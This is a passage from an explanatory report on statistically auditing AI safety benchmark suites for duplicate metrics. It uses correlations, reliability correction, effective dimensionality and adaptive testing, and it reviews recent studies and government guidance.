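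In the invented suite, 30 of the misuse-resistance requests are exact copies of requests used for the refusal rate, and another 15 are rewordings. Removing all 45 lowers the correlation between the two metrics from 0.80 to 0.72.

### Correlations

Balanced safety has a correlation of 0.45 with the refusal rate, which looks like mild agreement. But balanced safety contains the refusal rate, so the right comparison is with the simulated baseline. If refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would be about 0.71, and 95% of simulations with 40 models would fall between 0.51 and 0.83. The observed value is lower because the two components are negatively correlated. With equal spreads and a correlation of r between the components, each correlates with their average at

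√[(1 + r)/2]

If an equally weighted score correlates at 0.45 with each of its two components, the components correlate with each other at r ≈ −0.60. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) proves that equal weights are the best compromise here, so no other positive weighting would correlate above 0.45 with both components. The auditor reports the share of harmless requests answered instead of balanced safety.

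These are the correlations among the remaining five metrics, with a capability score from tests outside the suite in the last row:

| | Refusal | Harmless answered | Misuse resistance | Truthfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answered | −0.60 | | | | |
| Misuse resistance | 0.72 | −0.45 | | | |
| Truthfulness | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | | |
| Privacy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | |
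| Capability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

If the reliabilities are 0.90 for the refusal rate and 0.80 for misuse resistance, correcting for measurement error raises their correlation from 0.72 to 0.72/√(0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.85. If the reliabilities are 0.85 for truthfulness and 0.95 for capability, the same correction raises their correlation from 0.85 to about 0.95.

Adjusting for capability barely changes the correlation between refusal and misuse resistance, which falls from 0.72 to 0.69. But it removes the link between truthfulness and privacy:

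(0.35 − 0.85 × 0.40) / √[(1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.40²)] ≈ 0.02

The refusal rate and misuse resistance also share a judge. To measure the effect, the auditor regrades the misuse-resistance replies with a judge from another company. Suppose the correlation with the original refusal rate falls from 0.72 to 0.60. If both judges are equally reliable, the corrected correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.71, so the shared judge accounted for a noticeable part of the agreement.

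### Predicting something outside the suite

The outcome for this test should match the harm that a metric is about. For the two refusal metrics, it could be how often a chatbot resists paid human testers. Suppose that outcome correlates at 0.55 with the refusal rate and at 0.50 with misuse resistance. The refusal rate alone accounts for 30% of the variance in the outcome, and misuse resistance adds 2.2 percentage points by the formula for incremental validity. With 40 models, a gain that small could easily be chance.

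Privacy would look useless by the same outcome, so suppose the developer also counts leaks in a field trial. If avoiding leaks correlates at 0.45 with privacy and 0.15 with the refusal rate, the refusal rate accounts for 2% of the variance and privacy adds 18 percentage points. Truthfulness should be tested against capability, the metric closest to it. If the outcome is correct answers to users' factual questions, and it correlates at 0.75 with capability and 0.70 with truthfulness, truthfulness adds only 1.4 points to what capability accounts for.

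With more than two metrics, the auditor fits one regression with all of them and another without the metric being checked, then compares how much variance each explains.

### Decisions

| Original metric | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Keep |
| Attack success rate | Merge with the refusal rate |
| Balanced safety | Drop, and report harmless requests answered |
| Misuse resistance | Keep without the copied items, sharing one weight with the refusal rate |
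| Truthfulness | Relabel as factual knowledge and report with capability |
| Privacy | Keep |

Misuse resistance stays in the suite because its overlap with the refusal rate is only empirical, and nobody has yet trained a model on one and tested it on the other. Before relabelling truthfulness, the auditor could also run Desai and colleagues' relabelling test.

The changes can reverse a ranking. In the table, the old average uses all six metrics, with attack success reversed. The new average gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests (the mean of the first two columns), answering harmless ones, and privacy.

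| Chatbot | Refusal | Misuse resistance | Harmless answered | Truthfulness | Privacy | Old average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 95 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Y | 85 | 80 | 95 | 80 | 80 | 83 | 86 |

X did better on the old average because 58% of the weight went to refusing harmful requests and only 8% to answering harmless ones.

### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality (ED) summarizes the overlap in a whole suite as one number. It uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which give the variance along each principal component:

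ED = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

For refusal rate, misuse resistance and privacy, the eigenvalues are 1.82, 0.90 and 0.28, so ED is 3²/4.2 ≈ 2.1. With three metrics, ED ranges from 1 if they are copies of one another to 3 if they are unrelated.

There is a shortcut that doesn't need eigenvalues. The squared eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, so for k metrics whose squared correlations average q,

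ED = k / [1 + (k − 1)q]

The five metrics in the correlation table have q ≈ 0.146 and an ED of 3.2. ED computed this way adds no information to the correlation table, but it is a handy summary for a suite with fifty metrics. It doesn't count distinct properties, however. Six metrics that all correlate at 0.72 have an ED of 1.7, although each pair shares only about 52% of its variance. Five unrelated metrics plus a copy of one of them have an ED of 4.5, although they measure five things.

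*BenchScope* mostly applies ED to individual test items. Sha and Zhao make a table of passes (1) and failures (0), with tasks as rows and models as columns, and subtract each task's average pass rate from its row. They then compute the table's singular values σ, whose squares are proportional to the eigenvalues of the tasks' covariance matrix:

ED = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

They calculated ED for 22 benchmarks and suites, none of them a safety benchmark, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models, had an ED of 1.7. Two of the scores, from the reasoning benchmark BBH and the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of models. A benchmark of how well models call software functions lists 20 categories, but they formed seven clusters, and its ED was only 1.5.

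Sha and Zhao recommend four checks for people who maintain a suite:

- Flag pairs of benchmarks with a correlation above 0.9.
- Add different benchmarks if the suite's ED is below 2.
- Recompute ED every quarter.
- Check that a new benchmark's highest correlation with the existing ones is below 0.7.

The cut-offs apply to uncorrected correlations, so an unreliable duplicate could pass.

Sha and Zhao also say that when two benchmarks correlate above 0.9, one can be removed "without information loss", which seems too strong. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the leaderboard's ED by less than 0.02, but the top model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 ranks. Part of this movement comes from no longer counting one ability twice, which is the purpose of removing duplicates. But individual models can still have real differences even at a correlation of 0.96.

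ED depends on which models are tested as well as on the benchmark. BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, had an ED of 29 with 153 models but only 7 with ten of those models. Chance variation also inflates ED. Only eight of BigCodeBench's components were larger than those in shuffled data, and only two or three could be reliably reproduced. The sign of a correlation can also depend on which models are included. The math benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188.

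### Rebuilding each metric from the others

A regression can detect dependencies that pairwise correlations miss. Balanced safety correlates at only 0.45 with each of its two components, but a regression on both predicts it perfectly.

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, used this approach on 51 models' scores from 12 benchmarks that test how well models understand physical space, for example whether they can point to a free spot on a table. For each benchmark, they left out one model, fitted a regression that predicts the benchmark's score from the other 11, and used it to predict the missing model's score. They repeated this for every model and calculated the share of variance in the benchmark's scores that the regression predicted.

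The share ranged from 0.32 for RealWorldQA to 0.73 for Where2Place, with a median of about 0.47. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that a low share can mean a benchmark is distinctive or just noisy. Reliability estimates would help distinguish the two, but for many models only published totals were available.

They then adjusted for general capability, using nine benchmarks from outside the suite. The average correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. The two pairs they had flagged as substitutes survived:

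| Pair | Before adjustment | After |
|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |

All three pairs might have looked similar from the unadjusted correlations alone. Merging the two substitute pairs moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places in the average ranking, including GPT-4o, which gained nine.

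Navasardyan and Davtyan also propose a reduced suite of four benchmarks, but their selection method favors hard ones. It prefers benchmarks with a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that divides the typical difference between two models' scores by twice the average score. Hard benchmarks have low average scores, which raises their coefficients. Replacing accuracy with the error rate, an equivalent metric, lowers the coefficient of RefSpatial-Bench from 0.34 to 0.15 and raises that of SAT, an easier benchmark, from 0.10 to 0.21. The method would then choose SAT first instead of RefSpatial-Bench. Using the standard deviation would avoid this problem because it is the same for accuracy and error rates.

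### How many models are enough?

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for two observed correlations, assuming independent models:

| Models | Observed 0.5 | Observed 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 18 | 0.04 to 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.22 to 0.70 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

With 18 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with either almost no relationship or a strong one. Showing that two metrics are distinct can take many more models. If the observed correlation is 0.7, it takes about 75 independent models for the top of the confidence interval to fall below 0.8, the limit for "no problem" on Rönkkö and Cho's scale.

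Models from one developer are not independent, since they often share training data and methods. For two unrelated metrics, n models in families of m provide about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)c₁c₂]

independent models, where c₁ and c₂ are the correlations between models of the same family on each metric. If both are 0.7, 18 models in families of three are worth about nine independent ones. The interval for an observed 0.5 then widens to roughly −0.24 to 0.87.

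The cluster bootstrap that Desai and colleagues used accounts for this without a formula by resampling whole families. For the invented panel, each resample contains ten families drawn with replacement, with all four models from each. The interval is the middle 95% of the correlations from several thousand resamples.

For the refusal rate and misuse resistance, treating all 40 models as independent gives a corrected interval of 0.62 to 0.99. If resampling by family gave 0.49 to 1.03, the pair would move from a "moderate" to a "severe" problem on Rönkkö and Cho's scale, because the interval would include a perfect correlation. It would also include fairly weak correlations, which is another reason not to drop misuse resistance yet.

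Resampling can't make up for having very few model families in a panel. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran 54 benchmarks for AI agents on eight models from three developers, each with two kinds of supporting software. They picked benchmarks one at a time and found that after 12 picks, every remaining benchmark correlated at 0.7 or more with one already chosen. Many of these benchmarks probably do overlap, but the panel is too small to show how many. With eight independent models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. A benchmark compared with 12 unrelated ones would therefore have about an even chance of reaching 0.7 with at least one. Resampling by developer also gives only ten different samples, because there are only three developers.

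### Cheaper ways to get the data

Desai and colleagues have released the scores and individual answers of all 53 models on all 56 benchmarks, data that took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect. Anyone developing a new benchmark can therefore run it on some of the same models and compare the results with the released data, without rerunning the old benchmarks. Choosing 20 models from 20 families would be much better than choosing 20 from five.

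With so many comparisons, some high correlations will arise by chance. If the new benchmark were unrelated to all 56 others, its strongest correlation with any of them across 20 models would still typically be about 0.5. An author should therefore name the likely duplicates in advance or confirm a surprising match on other models.

The opposite problem is a new model that needs scores on old benchmarks. Item response theory can shorten these tests by choosing questions to suit the model. How much a question reveals about a model's trait θ is its information:

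information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Here a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. For a question with a = 2, the information is 1 if P is 0.5 but 0.42 if P is 0.88. A question with a = 0.5 provides at most 0.06, so it would take 16 such questions to match one with a = 2 at P = 0.5. An adaptive test asks the most informative question for the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the reply, and repeats.

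Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models that they had not used to calibrate the questions. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive questions estimated scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, with 97% to 99% fewer questions. The advantage over random selection shrinks for longer tests, and at 50 questions random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

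Short tests suit frequent monitoring better than a first audit. Researchers can't calibrate the questions until many models have answered the full benchmark, so the method doesn't help with a new benchmark. The short tests also use the questions that best separated past models, and a new training method could change which questions are informative. A developer who sees two short tests diverge should run the full versions before drawing conclusions.

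### Does anyone require a duplicate check?

No AI developer, government institute or standards body is known to require a statistical check for duplicate metrics. Existing guidance covers parts of one.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and wrote a checklist of 37 items for designing new ones. The most relevant items are:

| Checklist item | Use in a duplicate audit |
|---|---|
| Define each harm that the benchmark targets | Finding metrics that claim to measure the same construct |
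| Compare coverage with earlier benchmarks | Finding likely duplicates to test |
| Report agreement between human or AI raters | Checking the judge |
| Report how scores vary with random seeds, prompt wording and judge version | Estimating reliability |
| Record the judge model and scoring rubric | Finding shared scoring methods |

The checklist item closest to a duplicate check is the comparison with earlier benchmarks, but it compares the kinds of risk covered rather than the scores. Yu and colleagues tried the checklist on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, which fully met seven items. It met this one because its creators had shown that the most comprehensive of three alternatives covered only 71% of AIR 2024's detailed risk categories. That is useful evidence of broader coverage, but a model that refuses readily could do well in every category,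 so the extra categories might not change how models rank.

The review also gives reasons to expect overlap. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks tested only known, predefined risks and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. An audit of existing scores can find duplicates among such tests, but not risks that all of them miss.

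Government guidance is similarly general. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring and compare a benchmark with existing evaluations of similar phenomena, but it doesn't recommend calculating correlations or looking for shared items as part of that comparison. It mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, agents and how models tend to behave, which are the areas most safety metrics in this field belong to.

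In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced voluntary draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Another NIST report, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), describes statistical models that estimate uncertainty and question difficulty, which would help with reliability. In August 2026, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* described another draft, which helps organizations build their own tests. If many organizations do so, there will be more metrics to compare, and fewer models will have scores on the same metrics.
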